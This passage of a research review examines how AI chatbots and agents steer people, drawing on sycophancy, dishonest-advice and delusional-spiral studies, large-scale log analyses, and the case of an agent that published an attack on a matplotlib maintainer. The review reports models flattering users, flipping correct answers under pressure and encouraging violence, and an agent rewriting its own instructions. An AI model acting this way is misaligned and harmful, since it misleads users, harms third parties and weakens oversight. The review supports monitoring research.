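| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Instructed to validate the participant warmly | 11.8% | not given |
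| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The example 8-10-12 fits the real rule, but it could not show someone who had guessed "goes up by two" that she was wrong. Most people who saw random examples did not find the rule either. However, they usually discovered that their guess was wrong, so their confidence fell.

Some of the comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. The difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting examples could be due to chance (p = 0.143). Of the people who saw random examples, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. But dropout can't explain the confidence result. Even if everyone who left had gained 100 points, the average change in the random group would still have been about −32.

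Batista and Griffiths also proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis each user currently favours, and the users reason correctly but trust it, the average belief across all users does not change. Individual users become surer of what they already thought. Suppose clerks on average consider it 30% likely that certificates are a formality. After months with such agents, the average would still be 30%, but some clerks could be certain of the idea and many could have dismissed it. An employer tracking only the company average would miss this change, so it would also need to track the spread of opinion.

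The puzzle lasted about five minutes, had no stakes, and gave participants no opportunity to break a rule. It tests how people become confident in wrong beliefs, but not how they come to commit misconduct.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined what people intend to do after a chatbot takes their side. The study first measured how often 11 models did this, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

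They then ran two randomized trials. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants in both trials rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, with 95% confidence intervals.

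| Trial | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were at most half as large when people discussed their own lives, which is the more realistic of the two settings. The effects did not vary noticeably with personality, attitude to AI or demographics.

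Neither trial had a neutral chatbot, so the results can't show how much of the difference between the sycophantic and critical chatbots came from the sycophancy. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people stubborn, or it may have had no effect while the critical one made people contrite. The trials also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone went on to apologise.

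*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) reports an apparently conflicting result. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

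The chatbot was much more sycophantic than the human advisers. Measured with prompts that Cheng's team had developed, it affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. This comparison is fairer than one with Reddit users, who tend to be argumentative, as Maier and colleagues point out. Yet none of the differences in donations was statistically significant. People gave £25.80 on average after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice.

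The study used a different decision and an unmodified chatbot, so it does not replicate the conflict trials. It also does not rule out an effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the £4.60 gap between the chatbot group and the group without advice runs from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, although the main results were the same when the researchers excluded the doubters.

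One interpretation of both sets of results is that criticism may change what people intend to do, while agreement mostly does not. The flattered participants in the conflict trials would then differ from the others largely because the others had been criticized. The donors, who were not criticized in any group, would give roughly what they had planned, and the amount they named before the conversation did strongly predict their final donation. On this account, a sycophantic agent is most dangerous with a clerk who is already inclined to skip the certificate, because it replaces a colleague who might have objected. It would have little effect on a clerk without that inclination.

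### Advice to lie

An agent can also recommend misconduct outright. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (*Corrupted by Algorithms?*, 2023) tested the effect of such advice with a version of the die-roll task. The 1,817 participants rolled in private, and one in ten received what they had earned. Before reporting their rolls, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Some of the advice came from other people and some from GPT-J, an early open-source language model that the researchers had trained on the human advice.

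People who received no advice averaged 3.98, above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so some of them lied. Those who read the model's dishonest advice averaged 4.59, which is 0.61 higher (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.89), or about 0.4 standard deviations. Dishonest advice written by people had practically the same effect, averaging 4.58. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier experiment with the even older model GPT-2, found a larger difference, 4.99 against 4.22. The basic result has therefore appeared in two experiments, but both used short written texts rather than conversations.

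Two possible safeguards made no difference. When people were told that the advice came from an AI, the average was still 4.61. When they were advised to be honest, it was 4.00, although reminders about honesty had changed the behaviour of some models in the delegation experiments. An agent that reminds the clerk of the certificate rule before each order may therefore do little to keep the clerk honest.

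The reported sixes show how hard it would be to assign blame in a single case. Of every 100 people who read the model's dishonest advice, 32 reported a six. About 17 would have done so if everyone were honest, and another 4 or so would have even without advice. The advice accounts for the remaining 12. The experiment could estimate these proportions by using a comparison group, but an investigator with one of the 32 reports couldn't tell whether it was honest or, if not, whether the advice had caused the lie. Participants mostly accepted responsibility. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), those who knew the source of the advice averaged 28, with no significant difference between human and machine sources.

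Leib and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-J on corrupt advice written by people who stood to earn a bonus if a reader lied. Their experiment shows that people will act on bad advice from a machine, but not how often a modern agent would give it.

### What changes over several turns

Agents usually work in loops, in which they report progress, receive feedback and revise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, August 2026) examined whether such loops make models more sycophantic. The study uses "scaffolding" to mean only follow-up turns, without tools or memory, whereas the term normally refers to the software around a model that turns it into an agent.

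Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. In the baseline condition, they answered once. In the other conditions, the user asked "Are you sure?", contradicted the model's answer, or told the model to list reasons on both sides before answering again.

The mild question changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, although it contained no information. Contradiction changed between 15.5% and 34% of answers. On average, the models changed a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one in only 6.1%. Models that reason before answering were not significantly more resistant than the others.

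The study's figures are inconsistent, so it is unclear how much accuracy the models lost. Losing 19.4 correct answers in every 100 and gaining 6.1 should lower accuracy by about 13 points, but the study reports an average fall of 6.3. It also reports an average rise of 12.8 points in "truth-bias", the share of reviews that a model calls genuine, but its figures for the six models average 11.2. The share of changed answers is a better measure of sycophancy here than truth-bias, because the user sometimes argued that a review was genuine and sometimes that it was fake. All six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

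Longer tests use one language model to play the user and another to grade the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, which runs 20-turn conversations from 30 opening prompts on subjects such as conspiracies and AI consciousness. The grader scores every reply on nine criteria, including sycophancy and pushback (disagreement with the user). GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was much less sycophantic.

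*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026), the most detailed recent benchmark, measured how far models encourage parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond of the kind people form with celebrities or chatbots. A model played the user as one of four characters, such as a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do. Over up to 12 turns, the character treated the chatbot as more and more human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. A control version of each character did none of these. The researchers collected 800 conversations with eight models and scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

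The first column of figures is the average over all conditions. The second shows how much the score for accepting human qualities rose with each turn when the character escalated in all three ways.

| Model | Average score | Rise per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.15 |
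| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.99 | 0.22 |

Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than scale. Singh and colleagues chose models that were free to consumers in April 2026, so newer and paid models may behave differently.

The ranking is more reliable than the scores. The table uses the grades of Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the user. A second grader, GPT-5.2, put the models in almost the same order, but its highest average was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude. The two graders reached different verdicts on 10 of the 24 main comparisons between an escalating character and its control, and in 7 of those they disagreed about whether the pressure raised or lowered the score. Much of the difference came from how they used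 the bottom of the scale, with Claude giving a zero to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to only 9%.

CoMPASS is useful for detecting steering because of its method, which scores each turn of a conversation and compares the trend with a control conversation. But its scores do not measure truthfulness or rule-breaking, and an agent can be cold and businesslike while it talks a clerk into a waiver.

### Signs of steering that a monitor could measure

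A person being steered by an agent is unlikely to report it. In the conflict trials, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were as likely to call their chatbot objective or fair as people who had talked to the critical version. In the donation study, Maier and colleagues found that people considered an adviser less manipulative the more it agreed with them. A monitor would therefore have to rely on the conversation and the agent's logs, which offer three measurable signs.

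Suppose the clerk's agent objected to eight of the first ten uncertified suppliers in March and to one of the last ten in June. A grader that scores pushback in every reply could detect this decline in disagreement if the employer uses the same grader throughout and checks it against human judgement. SpiralBench and CoMPASS show that turn-by-turn scoring is feasible, but both use simulated conversations.

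Fading disagreement has two weaknesses as a sign. It misses agents that agree from the start, such as the chatbot in the donation study, which never openly challenged a participant's plans. It also doesn't show whether the user or the agent changed the other's position. The models in Jittham's study gave way because the user contradicted them. If the clerk argued with her agent until it stopped objecting, that looks more like laundering than steering. Fading disagreement points toward steering only if her own position changed after the agent's did. The agent may also have stopped objecting for an innocent reason, such as learning that the suppliers' certificates were on file elsewhere. Giving June's orders to a fresh agent with the same documents but no memory of the clerk would help distinguish these cases.

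**One-sided selection of facts.** Batista and Griffiths's experiment shows that selecting facts one-sidedly can mislead people. Cheng and colleagues found a simple sign of such selection in an exploratory analysis, where sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than critical replies did. A monitor could similarly count how often the agent's advice about lifting gear mentions the people who will stand underneath it.

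Tool logs allow a more exact test, because they record what the agent found as well as what it told the clerk. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the two pieces of evidence conflict in 48% of rounds. In those rounds, an impartial chatbot reports the piece that favours the user's view half the time, and a fully sycophantic one always does. An impartial chatbot therefore has a 1 in 32 chance of favouring the user's view in five conflicts in a row. Such a run justifies a closer look at one user-agent pair, but screening 10,000 pairs with fewer than 0.05 expected false alarms would require a run of 18 conflicts, or about 38 rounds. Real evidence is harder to interpret, because an agent may rightly leave out an unfavourable report that concerns a different machine. None of these researchers tried such a test on an agent's logs.

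**Answers that change with the user's stated view.** A monitor can replay a question with the clerk's opinion removed or reversed and see whether the recommendation changes. In the donation study, when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Not all of that change is sycophancy, since a good adviser should take account of someone who needs the money. But the clerk's opinion should not affect the answer to a factual question, such as whether a certificate is genuine.

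Researchers have tested this sign more than the others, but on models rather than recorded cases of steering. Its main practical problem is the number of replays it needs. Twenty runs of each version would almost always reveal a difference as large as 25% against 90%, but smaller differences require many more. Bhattacharjee's team found that a matching user profile raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 20% to 27%, at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need about 570 runs of each version. A replay can show that the clerk's opinion changed the agent's advice, but to find out whether the advice changed what she did, an investigator would have to compare her actions with orders she handled without it.

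## Studies of real conversations

Most experiments on steering take a single sitting, and the researchers decide how the agent behaves. Records of ordinary use avoid both limits, but they have no comparison group, and nobody collected them to study misconduct. Two studies from 2026 use such records. One samples 1.5 million separate conversations, and the other examines the long chat histories of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them.

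### A sample of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, covers 1,499,397 conversations on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values, which they call disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether the exchange could have such an effect. They rated the potential for each of the three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe.

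| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or fabricates information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in many areas of life |

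They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, treating the assistant as an authority, and vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis.

To protect privacy, they used a tool called Clio, which lets models analyse conversations without any person reading the raw text. The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
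2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation.
3. Opus wrote short descriptions of the behaviour it had rated.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300.

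These rates are rough. In a test on 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus chose the same level as a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not to measure such a rare category. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. Haiku made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale in a separate check.

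Some conversations contained evidence that harm had already occurred. In about 720 conversations (0.048% of the sample), the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 270 others (0.018%), users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that the assistant had drafted and that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider both figures lower bounds, because the model could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most of the people with distorted beliefs still held them and had no reason to complain.

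Little of this is misconduct, and the method would miss most laundering. The first step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think an assistant should empower such users. It would therefore exclude a clerk who openly asked for help favouring her brother-in-law. If she hid her purpose, her requests would look like routine office work, and Haiku would probably discard them too.

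The study is better suited to steering. Under its rating guide, a single false reassurance can count as moderate potential when safety is at stake, so telling a clerk that a safety certificate is a formality might qualify. But most of the potential it found was in conversations about private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

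### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the increase is unclear. High-risk topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and a new model would more likely cause a sudden jump.

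The share of rated conversations that are disempowering could also rise because of a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7%. An employer that studied only the sessions its staff had rated could likewise mistake a change in ratings for a change in behavior.

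### Why approval is a poor alarm

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. An employer that investigated only poorly rated sessions would therefore tend to overlook steering.

Ratings were also above average when users had already adopted a distorted belief. They fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that a person has recognised, but steering works by keeping the person from recognising it. The clerk who has signed twelve waivers would rate her agent highly because she thinks it has saved her a lot of time. In laundering, a high rating is even less informative, because the agent has done what the clerk wanted.

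The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) offers some evidence about this. When asked which answer they preferred at that moment, people chose a model's original answers over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not clearly more than half the time. Similarly, asking a clerk whether she would be comfortable explaining a decision to an auditor might be more useful than asking whether the agent helped.

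Formal approvals at work have a related weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and the company had a reason to stress how little manual approval achieves, since it was explaining why it had made automatic approval the default. Even so, if a clerk approves nearly everything, her approval of a bad order is weak evidence that she examined it. Her few refusals may be more informative, because they show what she was still checking.

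### Long histories of 19 people

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers left out histories with no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how often long use leads to delusion. One participant supplied 31% of the messages.

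The team read samples of the histories, drafted 53 codes for what a message might contain, and reduced them to 28. They fall into five groups:

- Sycophancy (6 codes), such as praising the user, dismissing contrary evidence or claiming that the user's ideas have historic importance.
- Relationship (4), covering romantic interest or friendship expressed by either side.
- Delusion (8), such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient or a user's belief in an impossible invention.
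- Harm (8), covering suicidal or violent thoughts and the chatbot's responses to them.
- Mental health (2), covering isolation and any diagnosis the user mentions.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A code applied if the score reached 7, or 9 for the most sensitive codes and a few others. Human coders then checked 560 messages, half of which the model had flagged.

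The model agreed with the majority of three human coders on 77.9% of these messages. Chance alone would have produced about 49.1% agreement, so the researchers used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was (77.9 − 49.1) / (100 − 49.1), or 0.566. The human coders' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.613 by a related formula for three coders. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task.

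Agreement on individual codes varied widely around the average. Kappa was 0.886 for a chatbot's claims to be sentient but only 0.028 for its expressions of friendship. An employer who adapted the method would have to test each code separately. "The agent proposed a waiver" should be easy to code reliably, while "the agent played down a risk" would probably be much harder.

Over 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, according to the study's introduction. A caption gives over 70%, possibly because it averages across participants instead of pooling their messages. Both figures need caution. The two codes with the highest reported rates were claiming grand significance (37.5% of chatbot messages) and restating what the user had said (36.3%). When human coders checked messages that the model had flagged for each code, they agreed with only about a third. Restating someone's point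 is also normal behaviour for a chatbot, and the study has no comparison group of unharmed users.

Two researchers read all 133 user messages that a model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. In response to violent thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged it in 33.3%. The study's text gives the rate of encouragement as 17%, which may be an error, since it matches the rate of discouragement. In one case, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

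The researchers did not check the chatbot's replies as thoroughly as the users' messages. In the test sample, human coders confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had marked as facilitating violence. If that proportion also held for replies to violent users, the true rate of encouragement would be about 10%. It may not hold, because a reply to someone who has just threatened violence is more likely to be about violence than a message chosen from the whole collection.

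### Who moved first

Moore and colleagues also measured which codes tend to follow one another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience.

That is weak evidence that the user led, because the comparison is with all messages, including those on unrelated subjects. Suppose that 10% of conversations are romantic. In those, the chatbot expresses romantic interest in half of its replies, whatever the user has just said, and elsewhere it never does. It then expresses interest in 5% of its replies overall but in 50% of those that follow a romantic message from the user. The ratio is ten, although neither party's messages have affected the other's. The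 type of conversation is a common cause, like the genuine deadlines that made an honest clerk and her agent look suspicious. A fairer test would compare messages within the same conversation and also check how often the user follows the chatbot.

Mehta and colleagues came closer to such a test with the chat logs of 19 people from the same research project. Their model accounts for both parties' earlier messages. It estimates how strongly a delusional message initially affects later ones and how many turns pass before that effect halves. The effect's strength is in log-odds, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

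| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

At first, the person influences the chatbot much more than the chatbot influences the person, but the person's influence fades so fast that the chatbot's is stronger after about two turns. The largest average effect is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, and it roughly triples the odds. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to trigger sharp increases in delusion, while chatbots sustain them.

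Errors in the labels could exaggerate the chatbot's role. If the labelling model overlooks a delusional message from the user, the statistical model may attribute the chatbot's reply to the chatbot's own earlier messages. The figures are also averages over many exchanges, so they don't show who started any particular spiral.

The individual histories differ on that point. One participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the participant that they were in danger. Another participant asked the chatbot to disregard reality.

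Sharma and colleagues have many more cases but see much less of each. When a conversation distorted a user's view of reality, the user had usually sought validation and then built on it, which suggests that the user started the process. But a transcript starts when the user opens a new conversation, and the influence may have begun much earlier. For example, a clerk might open a conversation in June by asking her agent to confirm that another certificate is unnecessary. She would seem to be leading the agent, even if it had given her the idea in March.

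An investigator with the whole history could test for the strongest effect Mehta's team found by rerunning June's orders with the clerk's messages intact but the agent's past advice removed. If the agent stopped proposing waivers, its earlier advice was probably sustaining the pattern. If it continued, the clerk's messages or the agent's settings would be more likely causes.

### Following people over time

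Studies that follow users for months help check claims about drift. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks across the service, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users changed far less.

The Decoder reported that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The difference could be drift, with each person supervising less over time, or people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more relaxed from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy Copilot users differed from light users even early on. Only a study that follows the same people could distinguish the two explanations. Automatic approval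 also removes evidence, because investigators can no longer measure how long a person took to approve each action and find four-second sign-offs.

If habits at work are as stable as those of Copilot users, a monitor would more easily notice a lasting change in one clerk's behaviour. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad features such as topic and message length, and a clerk could stop checking references without changing any of these.

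Experiments lasting several weeks have not shown that sycophancy makes people increasingly dependent on chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people used a sycophantic, a balanced or a challenging chatbot for three weeks. A direct comparison found no difference between the conditions in how use of the chatbot for subjective personal questions changed over time (p = 0.990). This use rose by a statistically significant amount with the sycophantic version but not with the balanced one, which can happen even when two trends are similar.

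*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in which the type of chatbot researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so their problems may have led to the heavier use. The paper recommends measuring the system's behaviour, the pattern of use and the effect on the user separately. For a clerk, these might be the agent's advice, how often she asks for it, and how many checks she skips.

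Research on agents at work has large samples but little data on each person. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages 1.7 sessions per person, too few to show drift in most users, and the study examined expertise rather than misconduct. No published study appears to have followed operators and their agents at work for months while recording whether they broke rules.

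### The privacy cost of long records

Detecting drift requires a long record, which becomes more intrusive as it grows. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot over repeated sessions and volunteered more about themselves. A clerk who has used the same agent for a year may have told it about her health, her marriage and her opinion of her manager. A detector that links her sessions would have access to all of it.

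Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise people, increase surveillance or lead to unjustified restrictions on their accounts. Religious statements and jokes are especially easy to misclassify. Someone could also use similar methods to find and exploit vulnerable users. Mehta and colleagues consider their own system unsuitable for screening or automated enforcement because its labels are not accurate enough and its data came from a selected group of people.

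Researchers can address the privacy objection by publishing only aggregates. Hicke and Tomlinson removed personal details, replaced names with anonymous identifiers and reported no figure based on 200 users or fewer. This works for research, but aggregates can't identify a particular operator and AI agent engaged in misconduct together, which is the purpose of monitoring them.

A more useful reply is to keep labels instead of text. The model that Mehta's team built needs only a yes or no for each message, in order. An employer could record that the agent proposed a waiver and that the clerk signed it, then delete the conversation. But some system still has to read each message to label it, and the labels may be sensitive too. Mehta and colleagues planned to leave message times out of their data release. An employer would need to keep them, because the case against the clerk or her agent may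 depend on intervals of minutes or days.

Deleting the text also makes decisions harder to review and contest. Mehta and colleagues say that any safety system should include human review and a way to contest its decisions. A clerk who has only a row of yes-or-no labels can't show that the agent's "proposal" was a joke or that she had asked for a list of every option. But human review intrudes on privacy. To verify the messages flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, Moore's team read 214 of them and found 63 false alarms. Their participants had consented to the research, whereas an employee may find it hard to refuse monitoring.

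As a compromise, the employer could seal the text for a fixed period and, if the labels trigger an alarm, open only the relevant part with the clerk's knowledge. It could also monitor only messages linked to an order, and so find the twelve waivers and the advice that preceded each one without reading what the clerk had told her agent about her marriage.

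## Three incidents in which blame had to be divided

An employer that keeps sealed logs can open them after an alarm. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, investigators had to work out what a person and an AI system had done together from whatever records they could get. In the first, an agent publicly attacked a software developer, and outsiders could not tell whether its operator had ordered it to. In the second, a hacking group used Claude to run an espionage campaign while hiding its purpose from the model. In the third, a Canadian recruiter spent 19 days working with ChatGPT on a supposed mathematical breakthrough that was not real.

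### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers review code changes. Shambaugh rejected it under a policy requiring human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) noted on 12 February in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The post was about 1,100 words long and mixed research on Shambaugh with obvious factual errors.

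The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through online accounts. Shambaugh had recognised it as an AI agent before the attack appeared, so he did not need a monitor to detect the harm or its immediate source. He did not know who operated the agent or what that person had told it to do.

GitHub keeps a public record of each account's activity, and a reader showed Shambaugh how to extract it. He published the results on The Shamblog, also under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February. It published the attack about eight hours in and an apology later in that period.

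Hardly anyone could have kept that up by hand for three nights, so the record makes it unlikely that a person was posing as the agent. It is much weaker evidence about the operator's role, because an agent ordered to retaliate would be active at the same times as one that retaliated unprompted, and the operator could have sent it a message at any point.

The agent's own account was muddled. In a GitHub comment, it said that only after the incident had its operator told it to work out issues with maintainers and not waste tokens arguing. It also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh gave the comment little weight.

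The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, The Decoder reported. The AI Incident Database reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of the operator's statement under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and said most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for six more days. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not", given the sentences around it.

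An operator who tells an agent to respond without asking orders an act and leaves the content to the machine, much as people did with the goal dial in the dice experiments. If the operator sent such a message that Tuesday night, they ordered a reply to Shambaugh without ordering an attack on him, and gave up their chance to read the reply first.

### A personality file that the agent could edit

The operator also published SOUL.md, a text file about the agent's character that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to champion free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks in the file that people use to get around a model's safety training.

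The file also invited the agent to revise it and asked it to tell the user about any changes, so the combative lines could have come from the operator or from the agent over a series of edits. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. Misspellings such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" suggest a human author, but many other lines have the style of a language model. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have absorbed ideas there. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added others.

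Blame depends heavily on who wrote which lines. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the operator chose an agent that would argue. If the agent added the line and told the operator, who left it in, the operator took part in something close to mutual drift. If the agent never mentioned the change, the operator's main fault was letting it rewrite its own instructions and not checking them.

A single copy of the file isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Shambaugh linked to a comparison of the file with OpenClaw's standard template, which shows what changed but not when or by whom. The template already invites the agent to edit the file, so the operator may never have decided whether to allow that. The agent had posted its own copy, which matched the operator's except for a few missing lines at the end, but the operator had access to the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent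 evidence. Style is also weak evidence of who wrote the text, because people paste in text from models and a model can copy a person's misspellings.

A dated history of the file would be much better, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward. It would need to record reliably who wrote each version, as well as when. An operator and an agent on the same machine may save files under the same user name, but an edit by the agent should also appear as a tool call in its session log. Comparing the history with those calls would show who wrote each line. The log would also show what the agent had read just before each edit and whether it told the operator afterwards.

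Knowing who wrote a line would still not prove that it caused the attack. An investigator could test whether it did by replaying the rejection many times with the published file, with the standard one, and with one line removed at a time. But the operator switched between models from several providers, so without a record of which model was running that night, the investigator would have to test them all.

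### What a complete log would change

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He doubts the operator partly because the operator is anonymous, the file can't be verified, and the operator may have wanted attention or had other motives. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although he suspects unconnected opportunists. To support the possibility of a human impostor, he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people masquerading as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook.

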